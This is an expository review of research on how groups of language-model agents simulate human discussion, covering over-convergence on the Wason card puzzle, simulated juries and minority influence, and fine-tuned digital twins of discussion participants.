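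After the discussion, 33% of participants were right. In one chat, the first person had chosen 6 and S, the second only A, and the third A, 6 and 7. The second pointed out that the rule does not require a vowel behind every even number, and all three settled on the correct answer, A and 7, which none of them had chosen at first. In 43.8% of the groups where at least one person finished with the correct answer, nobody had started with it. Another group of three unanimously chose a wrong answer, turning over only the A, after one member argued that odd numbers and consonants could be ignored.

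Disagreement at the start seems to help people with this puzzle. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) found in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* that groups with a greater variety of first answers improved more. That variety predicted improvement better than whether anyone had started with the correct answer. A realistic simulation therefore needs to start with the disagreements the people had.

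### Replaying the discussions with agents

Shao used 400 of the groups to choose the prompt version and temperature, and kept the other 100 for the test. These settings were tuned only to match how often human groups improved. Before running the test, Shao preregistered the study by publicly recording the planned comparisons.

For each of the 100 groups, the program created one agent per participant. Each agent received an alias, the four cards, the rule and its participant's first answer, but not the correct answer or the human chat. Only one of the groups began in unanimous agreement.

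In each round, an agent could pass or post a short message with its current choice of cards. The discussion ended when the agents had agreed for two rounds in a row, when all passed, or after 25 messages, the median length of the human chats. The program then prompted every agent for a final answer.

All of these agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Shao replayed each group three times in chat mode and three times in reasoning mode.

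| Comparison | People | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered: all 100 groups, carry-forward | 24.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| 45 fully active groups | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| 98 groups, submitted answers | 52.0% | 86.0% | 95.9% |

The preregistered comparison shows gaps of 62 and 72 percentage points, but much of that comes from silent people's old answers. Shao treats the comparison of fully active groups as the main result, although it was adopted only after the results were unblinded. Such a late choice can favour the researcher's conclusion, but this one worked against it by reducing the gaps to 34 and 44 points. Those figures are uncertain because there were only 45 groups. The 95% ranges are about 19 to 49 points for chat mode and 30 to 59 for reasoning mode.

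The comparison based on submitted answers gives almost the same gaps, but it does not independently confirm them, because it includes at least 43 of the 45 fully active groups. Its main flaw is that it counts all of the agents but only the people who submitted an answer. Fewer people can agree more easily, so this probably makes the gap too small.

The scoring rule also affects how the agents compare with people on improvement. If only an exactly correct choice of cards counts, agents in chat mode look much better, improving in 60.7% of cases compared with 41.0% for human groups. If partly correct choices earn partial credit, the agents look only slightly better, at 86.0% compared with 77.0%.

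### Stopping rules, remembered answers and a second model

Stopping at the first sign of agreement can itself produce consensus, so Shao reran the discussions without early stopping and let every group continue to the message limit. The rate of full consensus was 87.0% in chat mode and 100.0% in reasoning mode, so early stopping does not explain the result.

The request for a final answer may explain some of the agreement among agents. In chat mode, all agents stated the same choice in the same round in only 62.0% of groups, but they gave identical final answers in 86.0%. So in at least 24% of groups, full agreement appeared only when the program asked for final answers. Agents who spoke early in the last round could then take later messages into account, which would be ordinary peer influence, but the request itself may also have prompted some agents to reconsider.

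Alternatively, the model may have remembered the solution, since the Wason task is in many psychology textbooks. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" and kept the logic the same. The table shows the percentage of all groups that agreed on a right or a wrong answer.

| Groups | Agreed on right answer | Agreed on wrong answer | Full consensus |
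|---|---|---|---|
| People (carry-forward) | 11.0% | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| Chat mode | 54.0% | 32.0% | 86.0% |
| Chat mode, reworded cards | 36.7% | 43.3% | 80.0% |
| Reasoning mode | 84.0% | 12.0% | 96.0% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded cards | 24.7% | 74.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 42.0% | 65.7% |

With reworded cards, the reasoning groups were still nearly unanimous, but about three quarters of them agreed on a wrong answer. So they could reach consensus without the textbook solution, and their consensus did not show whether they were right. They may have done so badly because they had relied on memory in the original version, or because they misread the reworded rule, which Shao admits is less natural.

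Shao also tested a model from another family, Qwen3-14B, which reached full consensus in 65.7% of groups. The human rate was 24.0% under carry-forward scoring and 52.0% for submitted answers. Shao gives no matched comparison for this model, but the gap from the submitted-answer rate would be about 14 points, less than half the gap for DeepSeek's chat mode. Over-convergence is therefore not limited to DeepSeek, though its size seems to depend heavily on the model.

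### Consensus with the other agents hidden

Shao's runs with hidden messages separate influence from independent agreement, which none of those controls does. These runs kept the original puzzle, starting answers and message limit. The table splits the consensus rates given earlier into agreement on right answers and agreement on wrong ones.

| Mode | Messages | Agreed on right answer | Agreed on wrong answer | Full consensus |
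|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% | 31.0% |
| Chat | Visible | 55.0% | 32.0% | 87.0% |
| Reasoning | Hidden | 91.0% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Reasoning | Visible | 88.3% | 11.7% | 100.0% |

When every agent is good at a task, they often agree without communicating. If each of four agents independently finds the right answer 98% of the time, all four will find it in about 92% of groups (0.98⁴). At 33%, the success rate of people after their discussions, all four would be right in only about 1% of groups. Most of the consensus in reasoning mode on the original puzzle therefore probably comes from copies of one model each solving it separately.

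The small rise from 91% to 100% understates the effect of messages in that mode. The share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from zero when messages were hidden to 11.7% when they were visible. In chat mode, about half of the additional consensus was on wrong answers.

These results do not establish that agents in chat mode are more easily influenced than people. Of the 45 fully active human groups, one began in full consensus and 23 ended in it, a rise of 49 percentage points. Making messages visible raised consensus among the chat agents by a similar amount, 56 points. Part of the gap between people and agents may arise because the agents also move towards the same answer on their own. Testing this would require a control in which people reconsider the puzzle alone for a few minutes, and neither Shao nor Karadzhov and colleagues report one.

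Shao ran the hidden-message control only on the original cards, so it is unclear why wrong answers became common in the reasoning groups on the reworded cards. The copies may have persuaded one another, or each may have made the same mistake independently.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, ran a similar control on public policy questions, such as whether stricter penalties or voluntary efforts protect the environment better. Six agents with Korean personas, three on each side, each spoke once per round for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides, and on six of seven questions the even split became a clear majority. The agents also responded to one another more as the discussion went on.

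In the control, which Jang and colleagues call a sealed monologue, each agent saw only its own earlier statements. For five of the six models, the average final split was nearly the same as in the open discussion. An average can hide influence that pushes some groups one way and others the opposite way, so the researchers also compared individual groups. For the main model, GPT-6 Sol, hearing the others changed the final split by about a third of an agent per group, beyond the variation between repeated runs. Most changes of side evidently did not require other agents to listen or argue back.

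### Silence and abandoned starting answers

Only 0.2% of Shao's agents posted nothing, compared with 20.1% of people, although the program let the agents pass. Agents' answers therefore came up for criticism in nearly every round, whereas a silent person's answer never did. This may have raised consensus among the agents, but it can't fully explain the difference, because even among groups where everyone spoke, agents agreed more often than people.

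The agents also gave up their assigned answers easily. Only 34.6% kept them in chat mode and 17.1% in reasoning mode. Shao does not report how many people kept their first answers, but the accuracy figures give a minimum for how many changed them. The share of correct answers rose from 11% to 33% among people and from 11% to 85% among reasoning agents, so at least 22% of people and 74% of reasoning agents must have changed their answer.

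In reasoning mode, 85.6% of changes were towards the correct cards and 37.5% were towards the group's current majority. In chat mode, the figures were 54.8% and 40.5%. The categories overlap because the majority was sometimes right. Still, the reasoning agents seem mostly to have solved the puzzle again, after which they no longer represented the people whose answers they started with.

This happened even though the main prompt told each agent to reason from its assigned answer and defend it, and repeated that answer at every turn. Shao compared this prompt with two simpler versions.

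| Prompt | Full consensus, chat | Full consensus, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting answer only | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| With an instruction to defend it | 81.7% | 96.0% |
| With the instruction and a reminder at every turn | 86.0% | 96.0% |

Shao had predicted that the instruction and the reminder would each make the groups more like the human ones, but only the instruction did. Across four measures (consensus, improvement, deterioration and individual accuracy), the version with only the instruction came closest to people in both modes.

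Reminders had a much stronger effect in the policy discussions. When Jang and colleagues restated an agent's starting position in a single line, far fewer agents changed sides in every model. The difference may be due to the type of question, since an agent can solve a logic puzzle again at each turn, whatever belief is stated in its prompt, but a policy question has no such solution.

Reminding agents of their initial opinions can also make a simulation look accurate without making it more realistic. Jang and colleagues simulated a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, in which citizens gave their opinions before and after studying and discussing the issue. Telling each agent its respondent's real first answer brought the simulated final result closer to the real one. But the agents mostly repeated the side they were given, which brought the results closer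 because opinion in the real poll had hardly changed.

### Questions without a right answer

Over-convergence on a logic puzzle need not carry over to matters of opinion. In a small second study, Shao replayed a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 students in five groups. Eight students had job-hunting experience and twelve did not. The distance between the average opinions of these two sets of students shrank from 2.59 before they read about the topic to 0.60 after the discussion.

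The agents converged less than the students. In the two versions without reminders, the distance ended at about 1.91, a drop only about a third as large as the students'. Some of the students' change came from reading, which the agents did not repeat. Counting only the change after the reading, the agents' drop was about a quarter as large. Reminders brought the agents closer to the human result here, the opposite of their effect in the puzzle.

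This study is too small to establish a pattern, and Shao presents it only as a description. Each version was run once, and chance alone could have produced the change in the versions without reminders. Shao also processed the students' text with a local open model to protect their privacy, so the task may not be the only difference from the DeepSeek runs. The measure also differs, because two sets of students can have the same average opinion while the members of every discussion group still disagree.

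A larger study also found that people moved closer together than agents did. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five agents with human citizens' assemblies on 12 topics, including climate policy and health care. Members rated statements about the topic and ranked policy options before and after the discussion. Flechtner calculated the average distance between two members' answers, with zero meaning identical answers.

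| Groups | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.78 | 17.57 |
| Agents with a basic prompt | 6.56 | 6.93 |
| Agents with detailed norms for good deliberation | 6.51 | 6.77 |

People moved closer together, while the agents drifted slightly apart. But the agents began only about a third as far apart as people did, so they ended much closer to one another. This counts as over-convergence if the term means ending in closer agreement than people, even without moving closer together. The agents had no personas to give them different starting views, and in most cases all five ran on the same model.

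Flechtner then gave agents personas based on the answers of real assembly members and ran 60 discussions. The personas raised the starting distance to 27.7, more than among people, but did not make the agents change their minds as people do. During discussion, the agents came to agree more about considerations, such as which values and arguments mattered, but not about which policies to prefer. In the human assemblies, agreement on policies had risen even more than agreement on considerations.

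In *DEBATE* (2025), by contrast, agents discussing matters of opinion converged more than people did. In the nuclear poll, the human group barely moved. Among citizens who took a side, 59.3% wanted to resume construction after studying the issue and 59.2% after a three-day discussion session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real respondents, and the agents' support for resuming changed by up to 18 points during the simulated discussion. In all six models, most of the agents that took a side ended up against resuming. When the agents could not see one another's messages, the final results were within 9 points of those from the open discussion.

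The agents also gave little weight to their peers, and seemed to give more to their own earlier statements. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when an argument carried another participant's name than when the same argument had no source. When the label attributed the argument to the agent's own previous turn, between 81% and 93% changed sides. This may help explain why discussions on policy questions have similar outcomes when the other participants are hidden.

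### Measuring agreement by similar wording

Some researchers measure consensus among agents without comparing it with consensus in human groups. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had pairs of agents debate 362 topics from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Both agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. One played an evidence-driven analyst and the other a values-focused ethicist, while a third agent served as a neutral moderator. The average agreement between the two final positions was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza concludes that language models naturally tend to seek consensus.

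The agreement score is a cosine similarity. A program turns each final statement into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which represents its wording and meaning. If a and b are the embeddings of the two statements, then

> similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the results, and divides the sum by both lists' lengths. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the statements have little in common.

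Embedding models can give contradictory statements a high similarity score. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) gives the example of "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real", which a widely used model scores at 0.9, higher than Reza's average for agents said to be in agreement. A different model might separate these two sentences better, but the problem is general. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) identifies the shared wording of opposing arguments about the same claim as the main difficulty in telling them apart.

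An average score of 0.88 may not indicate strong agreement, because Reza's examples suggest that even polarised debates score high. In a debate about whether film critics judge films by ideology, which Reza presents as a case of polarisation, the score fell from 0.793 after the first round to 0.770 after the last.

Even a perfect measure of agreement couldn't show whether the agents had persuaded each other. One topic was a racist claim about the decline of Detroit. The agents moved sharply away from it in the first round and ended with a similarity of 0.993, which Reza describes as successful persuasion. But both agents were copies of a chat model, and each might well have rejected the claim alone. No run tested this by hiding the other agent. No pairs of people debated the same topics either, so the experiment can't show whether the agents agreed more than people would.

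A second experiment gives better evidence about influence within the simulation. Two agents with contrarian personas, running on a larger model, debated 100 topics with either a neutral moderator or a consensus-building one. Their final statements were more similar with the consensus-building moderator. The debaters and their personas were the same in both conditions, so the moderator probably caused the difference, but it could have changed the agents' wording more than their opinions.

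### Shao's six checks

Shao recommends six checks for anyone who uses groups of agents as evidence about human discussion.

1. Score people and agents in the same way, including those who stay silent or do not submit a final answer.
2. Preregister the test and run it on groups that played no part in tuning the simulation.
3. Where a question has a right answer, report agreement on right and wrong answers separately.
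4. Report how many people and agents took part in the discussion.
5. Name the exact model and version, and publish the prompts.
6. Repeat the test on different tasks, some with a right answer and some without.

These six checks would expose most of the problems in this section, but they don't include the run with hidden messages. A simulation could therefore pass all six and match the human rate of consensus even if its agents never influenced one another.

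## Dissent and persuasion by a minority

Some simulated groups have the opposite problem and rarely agree. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) gave twelve agents the roles of the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*. Eleven at first favoured conviction and one favoured acquittal, and 17 of 18 runs ended without a verdict. Dissent involves three abilities, and an agent may have one without the others, so an agent that holds out like this can look like a realistic dissenter without being one.

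Suppose six members of a committee want to raise the interest rate and the seventh, Ruth, wants to hold it. She keeps her stance if she still favours a hold after hearing the others. She dissents if she also votes for a hold. She persuades if some colleagues who would otherwise have voted for a raise join her. Ruth might keep her view but vote with the majority, or dissent for years without persuading anyone. On the real FOMC, where dissent is rare, most dissenters have already failed to win the committee over by the time they vote.

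Each ability needs its own measurement. A private question after the meeting shows whether Ruth's agent kept its stance, and the ballot shows whether it dissented. To measure persuasion, a researcher has to rerun the meeting with neutral text in place of Ruth's messages and see how many more votes for a hold her messages produce.

If simulated agents change their minds too easily, a dissenting agent joins the majority in the first round, and if they never change their minds, it keeps its position to the end but persuades no one. The minority never wins in either case, so a researcher who counts only minority victories cannot tell these two simulation failures apart.

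### How minorities fare on real juries

Criminal juries are a good source of evidence about dissenting minorities because most juries must reach a unanimous verdict. Jurors in the minority have to persuade the others, give way or cause a hung jury.

Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2002), in *Are Hung Juries A Problem?*, studied 382 felony trials in four US courts for the National Center for State Courts. They asked jurors to recall the first ballot on the most serious charge and compared their answers with the outcome.

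| First ballot | Juries | Acquitted | Hung | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong majority for acquittal | 71 | 67 | 1 | 3 |
| Slight majority for acquittal | 45 | 29 | 7 | 9 |
| Evenly split | 51 | 21 | 7 | 23 |
| Slight majority for conviction | 51 | 10 | 9 | 32 |
| Strong majority for conviction | 89 | 11 | 1 | 77 |

Of the 160 juries that began with a strong majority, 2 hung. The minority won, as in the film, in only 14. It won 12% of the time when it wanted an acquittal and 4% of the time when it wanted a conviction.

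These figures probably understate how much jurors influence one another. About four in ten jurors said their first ballot came midway through deliberations or later, when some people may already have changed sides. The table also does not separate lone dissenters from pairs. A strong majority here probably means at least ten of the twelve jurors, and one person facing eleven may do worse than two facing ten.

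How often juries hang depends on the court and on how a hung jury is defined. In the four courts studied, 7.5% of juries hung on every charge and 12.8% on at least one, but two of those courts had joined the study because they were worried about hung juries. In *The Hung Jury*, Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues give an average of 6.2% for state courts in large urban areas. The rate in federal criminal trials was between 2% and 3%.

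Mock juries hang more often than real ones, and researchers often limit how long they can deliberate. The majority's preferred verdict is still the final one about 90% of the time, according to a review cited by Hans and colleagues. Minorities that favour acquittal have an advantage in mock juries too. Mock juries convicted in 67% of cases when two thirds of their members wanted to convict, but acquitted in 94% when two thirds wanted to acquit.

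Jurors who hold out to the end usually had allies at the start. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who studied American juries in the 1950s, found that most hung juries began with a substantial split, even if only one or two dissenters remained at the last vote. This resembles Asch's finding that a single ally makes it much easier to resist a majority.

Jurors can join a unanimous verdict without being convinced by it. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues asked jurors what they would have decided alone. About 13% said they would have reached a different verdict from their jury's, and 54% of the juries had at least one member who privately disagreed with the jury's final vote. Some jurors may have misunderstood the question, and 12% skipped it. Still, a simulation in which every agent privately accepts the verdict would probably differ from most real juries, even if it reached the same verdicts.

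### Consistent minorities

Laboratory research on minority influence began largely with Serge Moscovici, who reversed Asch's design by placing two accomplices in a group with four real participants. All six named the colours of 36 blue slides. According to a teaching summary, *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time when the accomplices always said "green", and 1.25% of the time when the accomplices said it on only 24 of the slides. Consistency increased the minority's influence, but the effect was still much smaller than the one-third conformity rate Asch found with majorities.

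Moscovici believed that minorities change what people privately think more than what they say. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested this by also asking participants about the afterimage, the complementary colour that people see on a white screen after looking at a slide. Participants' reports of the afterimage shifted when the accomplice represented a minority, and shifted more when the accomplice was absent. Later attempts to repeat this result had mixed success.

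Charlan Nemeth's experiments suggest that a minority can be consistent and persuasive without being rigid. In one version of the colour task, accomplices whose answers varied with the brightness of the slides had at least as much influence as those who gave the same answer every time. Nemeth also found that people who hear a minority view tend to consider more possibilities, even when the minority is wrong. A dissenter can therefore improve a discussion without changing anyone's vote, and scoring a simulation only on final votes would not measure this effect.

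### The film as a simulation

Each of Ersoz's agents received a file with eight pieces of evidence and a persona describing its juror's occupation, temperament, manner of speaking and main arguments. A language model chose who spoke next, and the program took a vote every twelve turns. A run ended when a vote was unanimous or after three votes in a row with no changes. Ersoz tested GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, a chat model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, and ran each of the three versions three times. The table gives the average number of vote changes per run.

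| Version | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 11 to 1 for conviction | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Personas without an assigned vote | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Instruction to keep an open mind | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Ersoz concludes that the agents stick to their initial positions and that heavier training on human preferences makes models more rigid.

The film is a poor standard for judging realism. In the courts that Hannaford-Agor and colleagues studied, 77 of the 89 juries with a strong majority for conviction did convict. A realistic simulation that starts at 11 to 1 for conviction should therefore usually end in a guilty verdict, but none of the 18 runs did. Neither the eleven agents nor the dissenter won the other side over.

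The personas make that failure likely. The dissenter is described as "unshakeable in his commitment to justice", while another juror is "absolutely certain the boy is guilty". If both agents follow their descriptions, the jury cannot reach a verdict. Removing the line with the assigned vote does not solve this, because the descriptions still imply how each juror will vote.

The only acquittal came from a Llama run without assigned votes, and even that run does not show one juror persuading the other eleven. It took six vote changes, so if Ersoz counted changes from the first ballot, at least six of the twelve agents must have favoured acquittal on that ballot. That would fit the personas, since six of them, including the dissenter's, come with reasons to doubt the prosecution's case.

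Some jurors may have been persuaded even though the juries hung. If a hung jury started at 11 to 1 for conviction and had exactly one vote change, that change must have been towards acquittal, because a change by the lone dissenter would have led to a conviction. Llama's three runs with the open-minded instruction had five, five and eight vote changes. Some of these could be random, and Ersoz ran no version without the dissenter's arguments, so it is unclear how much the arguments contributed.

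The stopping rule also produces hung juries. The shortest runs ended after 36 turns, an average of three per agent. Real judges give juries more time. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues have details of 57 juries that told the judge they were having trouble, and 24 of them still reached a verdict on every charge. Ersoz argues that the rule detects a real impasse, but did not test this by letting some stalled runs continue.

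The conclusion about training has the weakest support. GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout come from different companies and differ in design and training data as well as post-training. OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4o's training, as Ersoz acknowledges, so nobody outside the company knows how much heavier it was than Llama-4-Scout's.

A better comparison is between a base model and the chat model made from it. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested such pairs from four families of small models, using factual questions and peers who argued for a wrong answer. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model gave up correct answers at least as often as the chat model. This suggests that post-training can make a model harder to persuade, which is the direction Ersoz proposes, but it does not show that more post-training explains the gap between two chat models.

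These simulated juries hung far more often than real ones. The small number of runs can't explain the difference, because even if such juries hung half the time, the chance of 17 or more hung juries in 18 runs would be less than 1 in 10,000. But all 18 runs used the same case and the same set of personas, so the result may reflect those choices as much as it reflects language models.

### JuryBench and first impressions

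A much larger study seems to confirm that simulated jurors resist changing their verdicts. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduces JuryBench, a set of 500 invented criminal cases with debatable verdicts. Agents with different political leanings judged each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Across 20 models, 68% to 86% of decisions stayed the same. In 15 models, the average verdict was slightly harsher with the statement.

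Wu likens this to human jurors who form an early impression and keep it, citing a rule that about 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening remarks. But in Hannaford-Agor and colleagues' survey of jurors from real trials, fewer than 10% said they began leaning towards one side during the opening statements, while 53% said they did so during the testimony. About 62% changed their minds at some point. The National Center for State Courts' *Hung Juries* describes jurors as forming judgements "surprisingly late in the trial".

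JuryBench does not really test early impressions either. Each decision comes from a prompt that already contains all the evidence, and the versions with and without the statement are separate prompts. If an agent gives the same verdict in both, the statement may have mattered less than the evidence. Wu also left group discussion out of the simulation, so the results can't show whether one juror could persuade another, though they may help a lawyer choose what a defendant should say.

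### Drifting agents and unconvincing agents

Two studies from 2024 found that agents changed their opinions too much. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) staged debates between Republican and Democratic agents on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, told only "You are an American", represented the model's own view. After each round, every agent rated the issue's seriousness from 0 to 10. The partisans' ratings moved towards the third agent's, and moved in the same direction when that agent was absent. Pairs of Republican agents became more moderate, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme when they talk to one another.

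The researchers then trained a small open model on 2,000 political answers from an agent with a given leaning. Agents running on the retrained model drifted towards its new leaning, although their personas had not changed. This is stronger evidence than the debates alone, because it shows that changing the model's leaning changes the positions the agents reach.

The agents rated themselves, which *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) warns can amplify a model's biases. It suggests using a separate model as judge. Jang and colleagues' runs with hidden messages support the main idea in another way, because they suggest that much apparent persuasion is drift.

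A language model's existing preference for one view can make a minority's influence hard to measure. If a lone agent defends the view that the model already favours, the other agents may adopt it whatever the lone agent says, and if it defends the opposite view, even good arguments may fail. A researcher can check for this by running each debate twice and having the minority defend the other side the second time.

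In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) put agents and people in the same game. Groups of up to six players discussed the best diet for health and the climate in private one-to-one chats. Players earned points for changing someone's mind and for holding the most popular opinion at the end. The agents used GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the 97 human players did not know that agents were taking part.

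| Player who could switch | Partner | Switched after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 13% |
| Person | Agent | 3% |
| Agent | Person | 32% |
| Agent | Agent | 21% |

After adjusting for differences between players and games, Flamino and colleagues estimated that agents' odds of switching were about six times as high as people's. They also estimated that people's odds of switching were about six times as high after talking to a person as after talking to an agent. The second estimate is imprecise because people switched after only 4 of their 134 chats with agents. The agents' readiness to switch was partly a design choice, because each persona included a level of stubbornness.

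In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human opponents in one-to-one debates, and more persuasive when it had some personal facts about the other person, so the finding that agents are unconvincing is out of date. But agents that can persuade people may not respond to each other's arguments as people would, so a simulated committee still needs its own test of persuasion.

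### When a correct minority can grow

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when a minority with the right answer can turn a group. When an agent disagrees with the majority, it either states the majority's answer or states its own. An agent that states the majority's answer may also come to adopt it privately. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider if it sees others disagree. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, the share of agents with the right answer changes in each round by a factor of

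> 1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

Here c is how often agents withhold their dissent, and a is how often those agents also adopt the majority's answer. The rate at which reconsidering leads agents to the right answer, minus the rate at which it leads them to the wrong one, is γ. The minority grows if the factor is above 1, or equivalently if c is below γ / (γ + a).

Suppose a is 0.5 and agents who see disagreement always reconsider, reaching the right answer 80% of the time. Then γ is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and the critical rate is about 55%. The correct minority grows by 16% per round if agents withhold 40% of their dissent and shrinks by 17% if they withhold 70%.

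Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on hidden-profile tasks. In every round, they asked each agent privately for its answer. The further a group's withholding rate exceeded its critical rate, the less discussion helped. Forcing agents to always state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. When agents instead had to state their own private answer, only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, improved, because the other three already gave mostly the same answers in public as in private.

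Reasoning models withheld less but adopted the majority's answer more often, and groups gained more from discussion when reasoning was switched off. An agent that speaks up readily may therefore still fail to hold a minority position. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports instead that agents that yield to the majority still represent their original premise, much like the jurors who voted for a verdict they would not have chosen.

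A lone dissenter can also protect others from a wrong majority. In experiments by Kumarappan and Mujoo, a small chat model abandoned 76% of its correct answers when three named peers argued for the same wrong answer. One dissenter who argued for the right answer lowered abandonment rates by 54 to 73 percentage points across three ways of presenting the peers' messages. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, by contrast, a single ally made little difference to small models. This may be partly because those allies only gave an answer, while Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter also gave reasons.

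Neither result carries over easily to a jury or a rate-setting committee, because both studies used questions with a right answer. In the model by Mansuri and colleagues, if reconsidering is as likely to lead to the wrong answer as the right one, γ is zero and the minority can't grow. On questions of judgement, a minority has to win in some other way, such as by changing what the others consider important.

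### Why some groups deadlock and others agree

Shao's agents reached full consensus more often than people did, while Ersoz's agents reached it much less often. The stopping rules could explain part of this difference. Early stopping did not explain the consensus among Shao's agents, but Ersoz's film simulation still needs the same check.

The evidence is mixed on whether fixed votes in personas, the most obvious explanation for deadlock, actually cause it. Removing the assigned votes slightly increased Llama's vote changes but had no effect on GPT-4o's. Shao's agents also had assigned answers, and most abandoned them even when told to defend them. Agents may be less likely to change their votes when given a full character than when given only an answer. Running the film case with the same opening votes but no characters would test this.

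The type of question probably matters too, because some questions, such as how much doubt is reasonable in a jury trial, cannot be settled by calculation. In Shao's small classroom study, agents converged less than students on a question of opinion. But Taubenfeld's partisan agents moved closer together on political questions, which also have no agreed answer.

The best-supported finding is that GPT-4o and Llama behaved differently when given the same personas and evidence. The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. The open-minded instruction tripled Llama's vote changes and had no visible effect on GPT-4o, though a small effect could have gone unnoticed with only three runs per version.

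Agents may converge when the model strongly favors one answer, correct or not, which would explain most of these results. A model may strongly favor one answer on a card puzzle or climate change but favor no verdict in the film's murder case, where the personas would then determine the votes. Researchers could test this by asking the model each question many times without a persona. If the explanation is right, groups should agree most on the questions where those answers are most uniform, and a minority should be most persuasive when it defends the model's usual answer.

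## Training and prompting agents to disagree as people do

If agents agree too readily, researchers can train the model further, rewrite the prompts or run the agents on different models. To test whether these changes make the agents more realistic, researchers need records of human discussions that show what each person believed before and after, and what they read in between. The latest version of the *DEBATE* benchmark contains such records for 2,788 people in 697 groups of four.

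### Human discussions and their digital twins

Each group discussed one of 107 statements on which Americans disagree, such as "Angels are real" or "Euthanasia can be justified". Participants first privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 and gave a reason. They then met the other three members one at a time. In each of these three rounds, both partners wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes. At the end, everyone privately rated their agreement again. All contact went through the study's website, so the researchers know which messages each person had received before writing each post.

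The researchers built a digital twin of each participant, an agent whose prompt contains the person's age, politics, religion, occupation and other details, along with their first rating, their reason for it and their first post. They tested the twins in two ways. In *next-message prediction*, a twin reads the real conversation up to some point and writes the next message. The program then replaces that message with the one the person actually wrote and continues. In a *full simulation*, only the first posts come from people, and the twins then respond to one another.

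A full simulation is harder than next-message prediction because errors carry over from one round to the next. Suppose a twin moves 0.3 points too far towards the middle in every round. In next-message prediction, the twin starts each round from the person's real position, so the resulting error never exceeds 0.3. In a full simulation, the error reaches 0.9 after three rounds, and the twin's partners have been responding to someone more moderate than the real person.

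Something similar happened with a participant who distrusted news organisations because billionaires own them. In the human chat, the first partner replied that people need to uplift the press, and the participant was still calling news organisations very biased in the last round. In the simulation, the partner's twin agreed at once that the owners shape the news and asked how to hold them accountable. The participant's twin welcomed the idea, wrote in its next post that such measures might overcome the owners' influence, and finished at 6, certain that news organisations do a good job.

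### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. The researchers trained three small chat models to produce the messages that participants had written, given what each participant had read. They then ran full simulations of groups left out of the training data and, in a separate test, of topics left out of it. The table shows the average change in the standard deviation of opinions within a group, for the models before and after fine-tuning. A more negative number means members' opinions moved closer together.

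| Test | Opinions | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups | Public | −0.085 | −0.179 → −0.106 | −0.326 → −0.145 | −0.348 → −0.118 |
| New groups | Private | −0.096 | −0.345 → −0.062 | −0.579 → −0.080 | −0.476 → −0.222 |
| New topics | Public | −0.113 | −0.101 → −0.083 | −0.458 → −0.265 | −0.556 → −0.252 |
| New topics | Private | −0.081 | −0.468 → −0.116 | −0.673 → −0.298 | −0.624 → −0.201 |

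Before fine-tuning, the twins converged more than people in eleven of the twelve comparisons, often several times as much. Fine-tuning brought them closer to the human level in the same eleven. The exception was Llama's public posts on new topics, which already matched people well. Training can therefore reduce over-convergence in these models, although on new topics the fine-tuned Qwen and Mistral twins still converged two to four times as much as people.

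The researchers saved a version of Llama after each of five passes through the training data and used examples from the test set to choose among them, so the test data were not completely separate from the training. With only five versions to choose from, this probably improved the results very little.

A bigger difficulty is that people's opinions changed so little. Twins whose opinions never changed would score zero, only 0.081 away from the human figure for private opinions on new topics and closer to it than either the fine-tuned Qwen or Mistral twins. Lower convergence could mean that a model has learned how people respond to arguments, or that it has learned only that people tend to repeat themselves.

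Some evidence suggests that the models learned more than repetition. Before fine-tuning, Llama's twins moved towards their first partner's view more than people did. Afterwards they still moved in that direction, but by an amount closer to that of people. However, a twin that drifts towards the middle whatever it reads would produce much the same pattern, because someone who starts at 1 can only meet partners with the same rating or a higher one. Neither test hides the partners' messages, so they cannot separate drift from influence.

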